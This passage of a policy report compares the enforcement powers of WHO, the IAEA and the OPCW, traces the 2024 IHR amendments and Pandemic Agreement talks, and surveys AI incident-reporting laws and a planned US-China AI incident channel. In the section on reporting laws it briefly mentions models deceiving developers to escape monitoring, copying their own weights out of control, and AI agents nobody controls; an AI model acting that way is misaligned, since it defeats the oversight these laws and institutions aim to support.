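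His best evidence is the 2003 SARS outbreak, when WHO publicly shamed China and even gave it an ultimatum, and China began to cooperate. When governments rewrote the IHR, rich countries wanted WHO to use unofficial information about outbreaks but not to interfere with their border controls. Developing countries wanted WHO to rely on what they told it and to hold rich countries to account for blocking trade. Each side wanted WHO to have power over the other, and they settled on rules that didn't let it compel either.

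The argument about enforcement is persuasive, but Benvenisti exaggerates how much information WHO lost. He writes that WHO can share independent reports with other states only after the affected government refuses to collaborate, but Article 11 requires WHO to share them in confidence if other states need them to protect themselves, as WHO did with reports of Marburg in Tanzania in 2025.

Other scholars defend a body without penalties. In *The New Sovereignty* (1995), Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that states usually break treaties because the rules are unclear or because they lack the means to comply, so help and persuasion work better than punishment. *The WHO in the Age of the Coronavirus* calls this the "managerial" approach and lists WHO's exclusive reliance on it as one of the organisation's disorders. For outbreaks, the argument in favour of this approach is that states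 will report more to a body that cannot use their reports against them.

Guinea's conduct in 2014 supports this view, because its government did not know it had Ebola and no penalty could have made it report sooner. But Tanzania withheld information from WHO in 2019, when WHO had no power to punish it, which counts against the view. A penalty for concealment could also discourage reporting, because a government that is already a week late would expose itself to the penalty by reporting and might stay silent instead.

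American aviation has a partial solution. Since 1976, pilots have reported safety errors to NASA, which cannot punish them. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. An authority for AI incidents could likewise separate the office that receives reports from the one that imposes penalties.

### Nuclear inspectors

#### How safeguards work

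Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. A state first declares its material and facilities. Inspectors then visit the facilities, weigh and sample the material, attach seals and cameras, and compare what they find with the state's records. The five states the treaty recognises as nuclear powers are also the permanent members of the UN Security Council. They do not have to accept full safeguards, though each has voluntarily opened some civilian sites to inspectors.

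This system worked poorly against a state that hid its activities. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme, partly in buildings close to ones they had routinely visited. In 1997 the IAEA's 35-state Board of Governors approved a model Additional Protocol. States that adopt it must declare much more about their nuclear activities and let inspectors into more locations, usually with 24 hours' notice and sometimes only two hours'. More than 140 states have brought the protocol into force, but it is optional.

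The IAEA can also call for a special inspection, which may include undeclared sites, if it finds a state's information inadequate. It has very rarely done so. Romania invited one in 1992 to examine what its former communist government had done. North Korea refused one in 1993.

#### North Korea

IAEA safeguards in North Korea began in 1992. Inspectors' samples soon indicated that the country had separated plutonium, a material for bombs, more often than it admitted. In February 1993 the IAEA asked for a special inspection of two sites where it suspected that North Korea had stored waste from this work. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA's Board reported it to the Security Council, which in May passed a resolution that only called on North Korea to comply, and China still abstained.

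A 1994 deal with the United States froze North Korea's plutonium production under IAEA monitoring. When the deal collapsed in 2002, North Korea expelled the inspectors, and in January 2003 it declared that it had left the treaty. It tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006. Only then did the Security Council impose broad sanctions, more than 13 years after the Board had reported the problem. In 2022 China and Russia vetoed further sanctions, and in 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the existing ones. North Korea was still on the Board's agenda in September 2026, according to the *EU Statement on Agenda item 6* (2026).

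The inspectors did their job by catching a false declaration within a year, but everything that depended on other governments failed.

#### Iran

In 2002 an exile group revealed that Iran was secretly building an enrichment plant at Natanz. The next year Iran agreed to apply the Additional Protocol voluntarily. In February 2006 the IAEA's Board reported Iran to the Security Council, and Iran responded by withdrawing the extra access the protocol had given inspectors. This is some of the best evidence that punishment makes a state less open. When Iran ignored the Council's order to suspend enrichment, the Council adopted a series of sanctions, as Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) recounts.

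The sanctions probably helped produce the 2015 nuclear deal, in which Iran accepted limits on enrichment and unusually thorough inspections in return for sanctions relief. Compulsion therefore had some effect, but it took nine years and also needed a bargain. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran gradually abandoned the limits.

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States later joined the attacks. Iran's parliament passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA, and the government justified this by citing the agency's failure to condemn the attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). By November inspectors had returned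 to many of the undamaged sites, though IAEA (2025) described this as insufficient. Iran kept them out of the bombed sites.

A second war began in February 2026. In June the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, expected an interim agreement between the United States and Iran to restore inspections, according to Pandey's *IAEA Chief Says Inspections Of Iran Nuclear Sites Will Resume* (2026). Inspections did not resume at the bombed sites. On 9 September the IAEA's Board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council again, with Russia, China and Niger against. ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) described new sanctions as unlikely because Russia and China could veto them. In October Grossi was still asking for access and told the Council that Iran was legally obliged to grant it, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to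 grant access* (2026).

Iran argues that the bombing made safe access "materially impossible", and its president has offered inspections as part of a wider settlement. The damaged sites may be dangerous, but that does not explain why Iran also refuses to provide updated reports on its nuclear material. Earlier inspections allowed the IAEA to put Iran's stock of near-weapons-grade uranium at 440.9 kilograms, potentially enough for ten bombs, but since June 2025 the agency has been unable to verify what happened to that uranium.

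North Korea and Iran are the hardest cases, so they make nuclear safeguards look weaker than they are. More than 180 states have safeguards agreements, and the IAEA's Board of Governors has found only six in non-compliance. Most of the others probably never wanted a bomb, but inspections let them show this to their neighbours.

### Chemical weapons inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons for every party, including the permanent members of the Security Council. The OPCW's inspectors watched the United States and Russia destroy their declared stocks, and they routinely visit commercial chemical plants. The plant visits are a useful precedent for AI because private companies own most of the data centres where training runs take place. Under rules on "managed access", a company can cover equipment or remove sensitive papers to protect its secrets,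 as long as it finds another way to show that it is complying.

On paper, the convention also creates one of the strongest inspection powers in any arms control treaty. Any party can request a challenge inspection of any place in another party's territory. The accused state gets as little as 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country and has no right to refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop an inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote within 12 hours to call the request frivolous, abusive or beyond the convention's scope. But the accused state can take up to 108 hours after the team arrives to let it into the site.

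No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection, although the United States has accused several parties of keeping secret programmes. An accuser might have to reveal its intelligence, and a search that found nothing would embarrass the accuser and help to clear the accused. After a former Russian spy was poisoned in Salisbury in 2018, Britain asked the OPCW to identify the nerve agent, not to search sites in Russia. The power may still deter some cheating, but nobody can measure how much.

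A great power might also not comply. A 1998 US law allows the president to refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, although the convention contains no such exception. The 108-hour limit would need to be much shorter for AI, because a developer could move a saved copy of a model abroad in far less time.

The Syrian case shows what the OPCW can do about a proven breach. Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals. Attacks continued, and a joint UN and OPCW team blamed the government for several of them. In November 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate. The OPCW gives no member a veto, so its members could then restore the power to investigate, voting 82 to 24 to let the organisation identify attackers itself. But the penalty they could impose, suspending Syria's voting rights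 in 2021, was very mild.

### Who can compel a state

The table compares the three bodies by the four powers.

| Power | WHO | IAEA | OPCW |
|---|---|---|---|
| To obtain information | States must answer questions, but visits need consent | Inspects declared sites, and more under the Additional Protocol | Inspects declared sites, and any site if another party requests it |
| To declare | Director-General declares an emergency | Board finds a state in non-compliance | Member states find a state in non-compliance |
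| To recommend | Non-binding health advice | Board calls on a state to correct a breach | Members can recommend joint measures against a state |
| To order, with penalties | None | Can suspend a member's privileges; refers serious cases to the Security Council | Can suspend a member's rights; refers serious cases to the Security Council |

The two arms control bodies are far stronger than WHO at obtaining information, but only slightly stronger at compelling a state that has decided to resist. Serious pressure comes from the Security Council or from governments acting on their own, as Israel and the United States did in 2025. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on sanctions or force. The United States and China could therefore veto penalties for their own training runs, and the cases of Iran, North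 Korea and Syria suggest they might also protect runs by friendly states.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran included a way around the Security Council veto. If a party to the deal complained of a serious breach by Iran, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them suspended. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so none could block the sanctions alone. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later over the objections of Russia and China, which still dispute their legality. A treaty on AI could make penalties automatic in the same way. But in 2015 the permanent members accepted the procedure for use against Iran, whereas a treaty that could halt the largest training runs would need the United States and China to accept it for use against themselves.

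## What states accepted and refused in the 2024 amendments

WHO estimates that COVID-19 led directly or indirectly to about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021. The pandemic was more likely than any other recent event to persuade governments to let WHO send inspectors or give orders. Governments renegotiated the IHR between 2022 and 2024, and the proposals they dropped show what they were unwilling to give up even after the pandemic.

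### How an amendment becomes binding

Any State Party or the Director-General can propose an amendment to the IHR. The Director-General must send the text to all parties at least four months before the World Health Assembly considers it. If the Assembly adopts the amendment, the Director-General notifies every party. Two periods run from the date of this notice. A state that objects must submit a rejection or a reservation before the first ends. When the second ends, the amendment takes effect for every state that has not rejected it. A state can later withdraw its rejection.

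Under this opt-out system, an amendment binds every country that does not object, so it can take effect nearly everywhere without almost 200 separate ratifications. The drawback is that a country can acquire new legal duties without a vote in its parliament.

Until 2022, states had 18 months to reject an amendment, and it took effect after 24 months. In January 2022 the United States proposed shorter periods, along with a long list of changes to the rules on outbreaks. African governments objected that the process was moving too fast. In May 2022 the Assembly agreed only to shorten the deadlines, to 10 months for rejections and 12 for entry into force, and opened a longer negotiation on everything else. Iran, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovakia rejected the new deadlines, so the old ones still applied to them.

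The Director-General gave notice of the 2024 amendments on 19 September 2024. Most states therefore had until 19 July 2025 to reject them, and WHO confirmed that they entered into force on 19 September 2025. The four states with the old deadlines had until March 2026 to reject them, and the amendments would enter into force in September 2026 for any of the four that did not.

The amendments took three years and eight months from the first American proposals to entry into force, even though they used one of the fastest lawmaking procedures in international law. Epoch AI has found that the compute used to train leading AI models grows fivefold a year. At that rate, it would increase more than 300-fold in the time the amendments took. If an AI treaty wrote a compute threshold into its text and relied on amendments like these to update it, the threshold would always be badly out of date.

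### The proposals

States proposed more than 300 amendments, affecting 33 existing articles and adding six new ones, according to Phelan and Gostin (2025) in *The International Health Regulations (Fourth Edition)*. The proposals came in 16 submissions, four of them on behalf of regional groups. WHO's *Proposed amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2023) published them as submitted. A Review Committee that included Gostin had four months to assess the proposals, and WHO's *Reference document* (2023) set the committee's advice beside each one. Third World Network, a group that campaigns for developing countries, accuses the Secretariat of using the committee to influence the negotiations in its collection of reports, *The Road to IHR Reform*.

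Governments negotiated largely in private, so public documents usually reveal more about who backed a proposal than about who blocked it.

#### More information for WHO

The United States wanted to strengthen WHO's power to obtain information, and after the outbreak in Wuhan it plainly had China in mind. Its 2022 proposals would have let WHO act on unofficial reports of an outbreak without first asking the government concerned to verify them. A government would have had 48 hours to accept or refuse WHO's offer of help. If it kept experts away from a site, it would have had to explain why.

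This was still access by consent, which is far weaker than the inspections most states accept for nuclear material. Yet governments adopted very little of it. WHO must still seek verification first, and a state can still refuse help without giving a reason. Phelan and Gostin find that the duty to notify WHO of a potential emergency did not change. They attribute this to governments that understood the importance of early warning but wanted to protect their sovereignty.

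By April 2024, a month before the deadline, negotiators had settled the articles on notification and unofficial reports but still disagreed over much of Article 13, on access to medicines and other health products, according to Knowledge Ecology International's *WHO International Health Regulations*. The articles on information were probably easy to settle because the demanding proposals had already been dropped.

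#### Binding recommendations

Developing countries made the proposals that came closest to letting WHO give states orders. One would have deleted "non-binding" from the definitions of WHO's recommendations. Another would have added an Article 13A, under which states would recognise WHO as the authority guiding the international response to a PHEIC and "undertake to follow" its recommendations.

A third proposal would have tightened Article 43, which lets states go further than WHO advises. WHO would have had two weeks to assess a border measure and, if it found the measure excessive, would have recommended changing or lifting it. The state would then have had two weeks to comply, though it could have appealed to the Emergency Committee, whose decision would have been final. If this rule had existed in 2021, WHO could have required governments to lift the travel bans they imposed on southern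 Africa over Omicron.

The Review Committee advised against making recommendations binding. British ministers said they would reject any amendment that took decisions about domestic health measures away from the United Kingdom. In November 2023, Slovakia's health minister wrote to the Director-General that several of the original proposals would conflict with the country's constitution and sovereignty. All three proposals failed. On Article 43, states agreed only that the Director-General may help two governments hold confidential talks about a border measure.

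Although poorer countries often complain of outside interference, they asked for binding rules because they expected the rules to constrain richer countries, which had closed their borders and bought up vaccines. The United States expected the information rules to constrain China. In 2005, too, each side had wanted WHO to have power mainly over the other, and the result was much the same.

#### An intermediate alert

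After the Emergency Committee hesitated over COVID-19, the United States proposed an intermediate alert for events that needed international attention but did not meet the definition of a PHEIC. Its proposal would also have let WHO's regional directors declare regional emergencies. Phelan and Gostin note that some researchers, and later the Review Committee, thought an intermediate level could fragment the system. Negotiators then considered a version called an "early action alert", but governments rejected that too.

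The critics had a reasonable point, because governments that ignored the highest alert in February 2020 might have ignored a lower one even more readily. But because states rejected the lower alert, WHO must choose early in an outbreak between declaring a full international emergency on thin evidence and issuing no formal alert.

#### A compliance body

The United States also proposed a compliance committee with six government experts from each of WHO's six regions. The committee would have examined whether states were complying with the IHR, gathered information inside a country if its government agreed, and made recommendations. The European Union wanted a body with a similar focus. WHO's African members preferred a committee of all States Parties that would discuss problems and help solve them.

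States largely adopted the African model. Phelan and Gostin report that many low- and middle-income countries had asked for money to implement the IHR. These countries had reason to fear that a compliance committee would mainly criticise them for lacking laboratories they could not afford.

Poorer countries had less success in widening the purpose of the IHR. *WGIHR Newsletter 1* (2023), from the People's Health Movement, a network of health campaigners, reports that Botswana, Kenya, Eswatini and Peru wanted Article 2 to cover equity, solidarity and stronger health systems. Richer countries generally opposed changing that article. The 2024 amendments put equity and solidarity in Article 3, as principles for applying the rules, and added only the aim of preparing for the spread of disease to Article 2.

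### What passed

The Assembly adopted the amendments by consensus on 1 June 2024, in the last hours of its annual meeting. The most visible change is the pandemic emergency. The Director-General can declare one if a PHEIC involves a communicable disease and meets four conditions, the first three of which can be met by a high risk alone:

- The disease is spreading widely in several countries.
- It is overwhelming their health systems.
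- It is causing substantial social or economic disruption.
- It requires rapid international action involving the whole of government and society.

A Director-General can therefore declare a pandemic emergency before a pandemic has begun, but the declaration brings no additional powers under the IHR. Phelan and Gostin point out that the amendments mostly add the new term wherever the text already mentioned a PHEIC. The term's value depends on whether governments take it more seriously than a PHEIC, as they did when Tedros used the word "pandemic" in March 2020.

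Each state must also have a National IHR Authority to coordinate its ministries. The 2005 text required only an office for communicating with WHO, and that office was often too junior to instruct anyone.

The equity clauses give most of the work to WHO. During a PHEIC, it must assess what health products countries need, publish the results, and try to remove barriers to fair access. States must support this work, but only "subject to applicable law and available resources", so a government that keeps vaccines for its own citizens can probably do so lawfully. Developing countries had asked for a new fund. The amendments instead created a Coordinating Financial Mechanism, which identifies existing sources of money and tries to attract more, but doesn't oblige anyone to pay.

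The table compares the most ambitious proposals with the adopted text.

| Power | Ambitious proposal | Adopted in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| To obtain information | Reasons for refusing access to a site; no need to seek verification first | Firmer wording ("should" for "may"); officials must assess clusters of unexplained respiratory disease |
| To declare an emergency | Intermediate and regional alerts | Pandemic emergency |
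| To recommend measures | Advice on lifting border measures within two weeks | WHO must consider health products, supply chains and health workers' travel |
| To order measures | An undertaking to follow WHO's advice; final rulings on border measures | Nothing |

The 2024 amendments slightly expanded WHO's power to declare an emergency but hardly changed its powers to obtain information and recommend measures, and WHO still cannot give orders. This is discouraging for anyone who expects governments to create a strong AI authority after a disaster.

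Timing may explain some of this. Governments rewrote the IHR within two years of SARS, while the fear was recent. The June 2024 amendments came more than four years after the first COVID-19 cases, when vaccines had removed most of the danger and voters in many countries associated emergency powers with lockdowns they resented. Negotiators might concede more while a danger is still growing, but they might also have less time to write good rules, which is an argument for drafting an AI agreement before anyone needs it.

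Phelan and Gostin are more hopeful about the Assembly's lawmaking power. Governments have now used it to make rules about financing and the supply of medicines, and Phelan and Gostin see this as evidence that states accept a broad reading of what the Assembly can regulate. That seems right as a matter of law, but states may have accepted the wider subject matter because the new duties were so weak.

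### The claim that WHO gained power over governments

On 18 July 2025, the day before the deadline, US health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and secretary of state Marco Rubio announced that the United States was rejecting the amendments. They claimed that the new text would give WHO "the ability to order global lockdowns". Kennedy added that it opened the door to "narrative management, propaganda, and censorship".

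The amended IHR do not support the claim about lockdowns. Article 1 still defines both kinds of recommendation as "non-binding advice", Article 3 still affirms states' sovereign right to make their own health laws, and the new committee can't punish anyone. The claim would have been a much fairer criticism of some of the 2022 proposals, but governments had removed those from the text more than a year before the announcement.

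The complaint about censorship has slightly more basis. Annex 1 lists the capacities every state must develop, and these now include addressing misinformation and disinformation as part of risk communication. The text does not define misinformation, and it gives WHO no authority over what anyone publishes. But Switzerland, which accepted the rest of the amendments, entered a reservation on this point to protect freedom of expression, so the concern was not limited to governments hostile to WHO.

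Critics also had a legitimate complaint about procedure. Although WHO had circulated the original proposals long before, governments finished the text only on the day they adopted it, and it would bind any country that failed to object in time. An AI authority that made rules this way would face the same complaint, probably in a harsher form, because its rules would affect some of the world's most valuable companies.

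### The eleven rejections

Eleven states rejected the 2024 amendments. Seven of them gave procedural reasons:

- Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, the Netherlands and the Philippines said that they had not completed the approval their national law required. Most of them promised to withdraw the rejection once they had.
- Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States appear to have had political reasons. Argentina cited legal, institutional and budgetary implications, and Israel "the continuation of the current circumstances". Italy and the United States gave no reasons in their formal notices.

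All eleven rejections apparently still stood at the end of 2025. Eight other states, including France and South Africa, accepted the amendments but took up to an extra year to change their national laws. China also accepted the amendments.

The amendments took effect on 19 September 2025 for 182 of the 196 States Parties, a count that excludes the states that rejected them and the three others with the old deadlines. Ordinary treaties rarely reach so many countries within 16 months of adoption. But four of the seven members of the G7 group of rich democracies rejected the amendments. Rejections like these matter more for AI than for disease, because a halt to training would need only a few states, but they would have to include the United States.

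The shorter deadlines of 2022 probably contributed to the procedural rejections, because ten months is little time for a parliament to approve an international agreement. But more time might not have been enough. The Netherlands still had the old 18 months, and it concluded more than a year before its deadline that it could not finish in time.

Different versions of the International Health Regulations (IHR) now apply to different countries. If the Director-General declares a pandemic emergency, the term will have no legal meaning for the states that rejected it, but the underlying public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) will still have legal meaning for them.

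### The United States outside WHO

In January 2025, on his first day back in office, President Trump ordered the United States to leave WHO and to stop negotiating on the IHR amendments and a planned pandemic treaty. The withdrawal took effect a year later. It did not clearly end the country's obligations under the IHR, because WHO membership and being a State Party to the IHR are legally separate, as Phelan and Gostin explain.

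The IHR allow a non-member that has joined them to withdraw on six months' notice, but they have no rule for a member that leaves WHO. One view is that the United States remains bound by the 2005 text, with the minor changes of 2014 and 2022, until it also withdraws from the IHR. The opposing view is that the obligations end with membership, because WHO's constitution makes regulations binding on members. The first view seems stronger, since the US government said in July 2025, while already leaving WHO, that the 2024 amendments would become binding unless it rejected them. The question may not matter much in practice, because no court is likely to decide it.

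The American reversal shows the risk of relying on any one government's support. In 2022 the United States proposed some of the strongest new rules on information and compliance. In 2024 it joined the consensus on a much weaker text, and in 2025 a new administration rejected even that. The United States has also left WHO, although WHO could only advise it. A body that could order it to stop a training run would give it a stronger reason to leave, so an AI agreement would need withdrawal rules that allow time to respond, such as a long notice period during which inspections continue.

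### The implementation committee

Instead of a compliance body, governments created the States Parties Committee for the Implementation of the International Health Regulations (IHR), which first met in Geneva from 31 August to 2 September 2026. The IHR required the committee to adopt terms of reference at that meeting for itself, a technical subcommittee and the new financial mechanism. The terms for the committee and the financial mechanism needed consensus, so a single government could hold them up.

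*Draft ToR of IHR Implementation Committee Risks Compromising States Parties' Oversight* (Ramakrishnan and Gopakumar, 2026), written for Third World Network, describes the committee's draft terms of reference. The committee would provide "a forum and a community of practice" in which governments learn from one another. The draft lists six areas of work, such as national laws, emergency arrangements and financing. Only one of them mentions adherence to the rules, and only for requirements "of an administrative nature". Under this draft, a government that had hidden an outbreak would have little to fear from the committee.

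Ramakrishnan and Gopakumar raise a different objection, that the draft would not let states supervise WHO. They complain that more than three months into the Ebola PHEIC, WHO had not published the assessment of health products that the amended Article 13 requires during an emergency. They also object that the committee's two officers would choose the subcommittee from existing lists of experts, with the Secretariat's help, so most governments would have no part in the choice. Their concern about the subcommittee seems justified, because whoever selects the experts can influence which failures receive attention. An AI authority would have a similar problem if it drew its technical experts from the few companies that train the largest models.

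### The Pandemic Agreement and the price of information

Many developing countries regarded the IHR amendments as half of a bargain. The other half is the Pandemic Agreement, a separate treaty that the Assembly adopted in May 2025. In a committee vote the day before, 124 countries supported it, none opposed it and 11 abstained. It is an ordinary opt-in treaty and needs 60 ratifications to take effect.

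Negotiators took unusual care to deny WHO the power to give orders. One clause of the treaty states that nothing in it gives the Secretariat "any authority to direct, order, alter or otherwise prescribe" a country's laws or policies, and specifically mentions travel bans, vaccination mandates and lockdowns. The clause was partly a response to public fears, but governments also did not want WHO to have this power.

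No country can ratify the agreement yet, because governments have not finished its annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing. WHO describes the aim as sharing dangerous pathogens quickly and sharing the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments fairly, "on equal footing". Under the agreement, participating manufacturers would make 20% of their production of these goods available to WHO during a pandemic emergency, donating at least half of that and providing the rest at affordable prices.

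The demand for benefits in exchange for samples is older than COVID-19. Around the start of 2007, Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu to WHO's laboratories after learning that a foreign company had used an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine. Indonesia expected that it would be unable to afford or obtain such vaccines in a pandemic. Its refusal endangered other countries, which needed the samples to track how the virus was changing, but it helped bring about an influenza framework that WHO's members agreed on in 2011. Under that framework, companies that use the shared viruses contribute money and promise vaccines, medicines or other benefits.

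Governments had planned to complete the new annex by May 2026 but missed that date. Health Policy Watch's *Member States Support Extending Talks on Pandemic Agreement Annex, Propose New ‘Method’* reports that all of WHO's members supported more talks. On 22 May the Assembly allowed another year for them.

In July the African Group and the European Union presented rival plans. According to Buder's *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (2026), both include a network of laboratories coordinated by WHO and legally binding contracts with users of the material. They disagree about where to keep samples and genetic sequences, on what conditions to release them, and when a company's obligation to share benefits begins. Governments also disagree about how much of the contracts to fix in advance. In December 2025 more than 80 states, most of them developing countries, submitted draft standard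 contracts. Under the alternative, the annex would set only minimum terms and WHO would negotiate the rest with each manufacturer, which would leave poorer countries less certain of what they would receive. The July round ended without a breakthrough (BSS, *Pandemic treaty talks roll on into September*, 2026).

Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reports that in the September round many countries, particularly developed ones, wanted states to notify WHO within 24 hours of identifying a pathogen with pandemic potential. The European Union was worried that a country might find such a pathogen and keep quiet because it posed no immediate risk. Other countries wanted to assess the risk before notifying WHO, since a new virus found in a remote animal population might threaten nobody.

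Some developed countries also wanted access to pathogens that might cause a PHEIC, but would not promise health products unless the outbreak became a pandemic emergency. One delegate from a developing country told Ramakrishnan that such countries could not accept a duty to share samples and sequences without contracts and benefits at the early stages. Ramakrishnan also writes for Third World Network and does not name the delegates, but the position is consistent with what Indonesia did in 2007. It also makes sense, because a country has most of its bargaining power before it hands over the sample.

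The latest round of negotiations ended on 13 November 2026. Tovar da Silva Nunes, the Brazilian ambassador who co-chairs the talks, said negotiators had made considerable progress on both access and benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). The annex is still unfinished, and WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* gives May 2027 as the target for completing it.

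For now, a country that discovers a dangerous new virus must tell WHO, but the IHR do not clearly oblige it to hand over a sample. Laboratories elsewhere need the virus or its genetic sequence to develop tests and vaccines, so notification alone is of limited use to them. A rule that required AI developers only to report incidents would have a similar gap, because a developer could report that a model had behaved dangerously without letting any outsider examine the model.

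## Who can learn of an AI incident or stop a training run today

Several laws now require AI developers to report dangerous incidents, but the reports go to regulators at home, who have no duty to warn other countries. China and the United States have agreed to tell each other about serious incidents but have not published how they will do so. No law in China, the United States or the European Union clearly lets officials stop a training run because it is dangerous, so for now a halt depends mostly on the developer.

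### Reporting laws

Three laws matter most. All of them apply only to developers of very large models, and all of them measure size by training compute.

| Law | Who reports | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | Providers of models above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice |
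| California's SB 53 (2025) | Developers of models above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | Developers above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP with revenue over $500 million | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours, from January 2027 |

The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a breach of fundamental rights, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, sets specific reporting deadlines where the Act is vague. A company has two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other harm, counted from when it learns that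 its model was involved. Security breaches include the theft of a model's weights and a model copying its own weights out of the developer's control. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025 but must still comply with the Act.

California's law, in force since January 2026, defines a "critical safety incident" to cover deaths or injuries that result from stolen weights or loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophe. It defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The term also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such deception and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. If an incident puts lives in imminent danger, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. New York's law borrows most of its terms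 from California's.

Apart from the clauses on deception and security breaches, a developer generally has to report only after someone has been hurt or something has been damaged. The IHR require a state to report much earlier, when an event may become an emergency. An authority that wanted to stop a training run would need reports that early, because a model in training has usually had little chance to hurt anyone. Even the clause on deception leaves the developer to decide whether the risk has materially increased, much as health officials decide whether an outbreak is likely to cross a border.

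The compute thresholds will also become less useful. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Even at the slowest rate, a model that needed 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP at the start of 2026 would need about a ninth as much two years later. A developer could then build an equally capable model without coming under California's law.

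An authority also needs to know that a run is happening. The EU AI Act requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP threshold, or of learning that a model will cross it. Companies reserve chips well in advance, so the notice can be due before training starts. An executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 set a similar rule in the United States for runs above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, but President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.

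The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is trivial for a company that trains models in a $35 billion data centre. Its whistleblower protections may do more than the fines to prevent concealment, because they make outsiders more likely to find out what a company is hiding.

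The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, has tried to make AI incident reports comparable across countries. Its *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* (2025) lists 29 items that a report can contain, seven of them mandatory for anyone who uses the framework. They include what happened, who suffered harm and which system was involved. The framework would save an international body a lot of work, but it does not require anyone to file a report, and it sets no deadline.

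None of these rules requires one country to tell another about an incident, and a Chinese official would have no right to ask about a near-disaster at an American developer. California's emergency office may pass reports to the US federal government, but it doesn't have to, and the law does not mention foreign governments. The EU comes closest. Its separate rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, require a national authority that learns of a serious incident to notify the Commission immediately. But the EU's members already share a market and a court, and in July 2026 they postponed the duties for high-risk systems until at least December 2027.

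### The channel between Washington and Beijing

After talks with Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced in New York on 20 September 2026 that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Sedensky (2026), in *Bessent*, quotes him as wanting the two leading AI powers to move "from opaque to more transparency". Five days later, at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to create such a mechanism.

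The written agreement is a single point in a list of eight, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The countries agree to hold an AI dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and "to establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The agreement does not define an incident, set a deadline or make any particular report compulsory. The White House's text, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is almost identical, except that it uses the administration's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence" or SI, and sets the next exchange "by" November. This close match suggests that officials negotiated the wording carefully, so the omissions are probably deliberate.

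Bessent gave more detail in October, when he told Axios that the talks had covered AI agents that nobody controls, and criminals or terrorists who use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons. *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) also reports his view that China had underestimated how powerful its freely available models were. Bessent cited an incident in which Kimi, a Chinese model, sent sensitive Chinese data to the American company Anthropic.

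On 10 November Bessent spoke on the subject at a gala in New York, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). He said the channel would carry prompt notices of serious incidents involving each country's models, and that the two governments would also compare methods of testing models before release. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) notes that he gave no start date and did not explain how officials would handle an alert. A week later, neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). By early December neither had announced that the channel was working, and there is no public evidence that anyone has used it.

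Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day Euronews published *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). According to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account called for keeping AI "always under human control".

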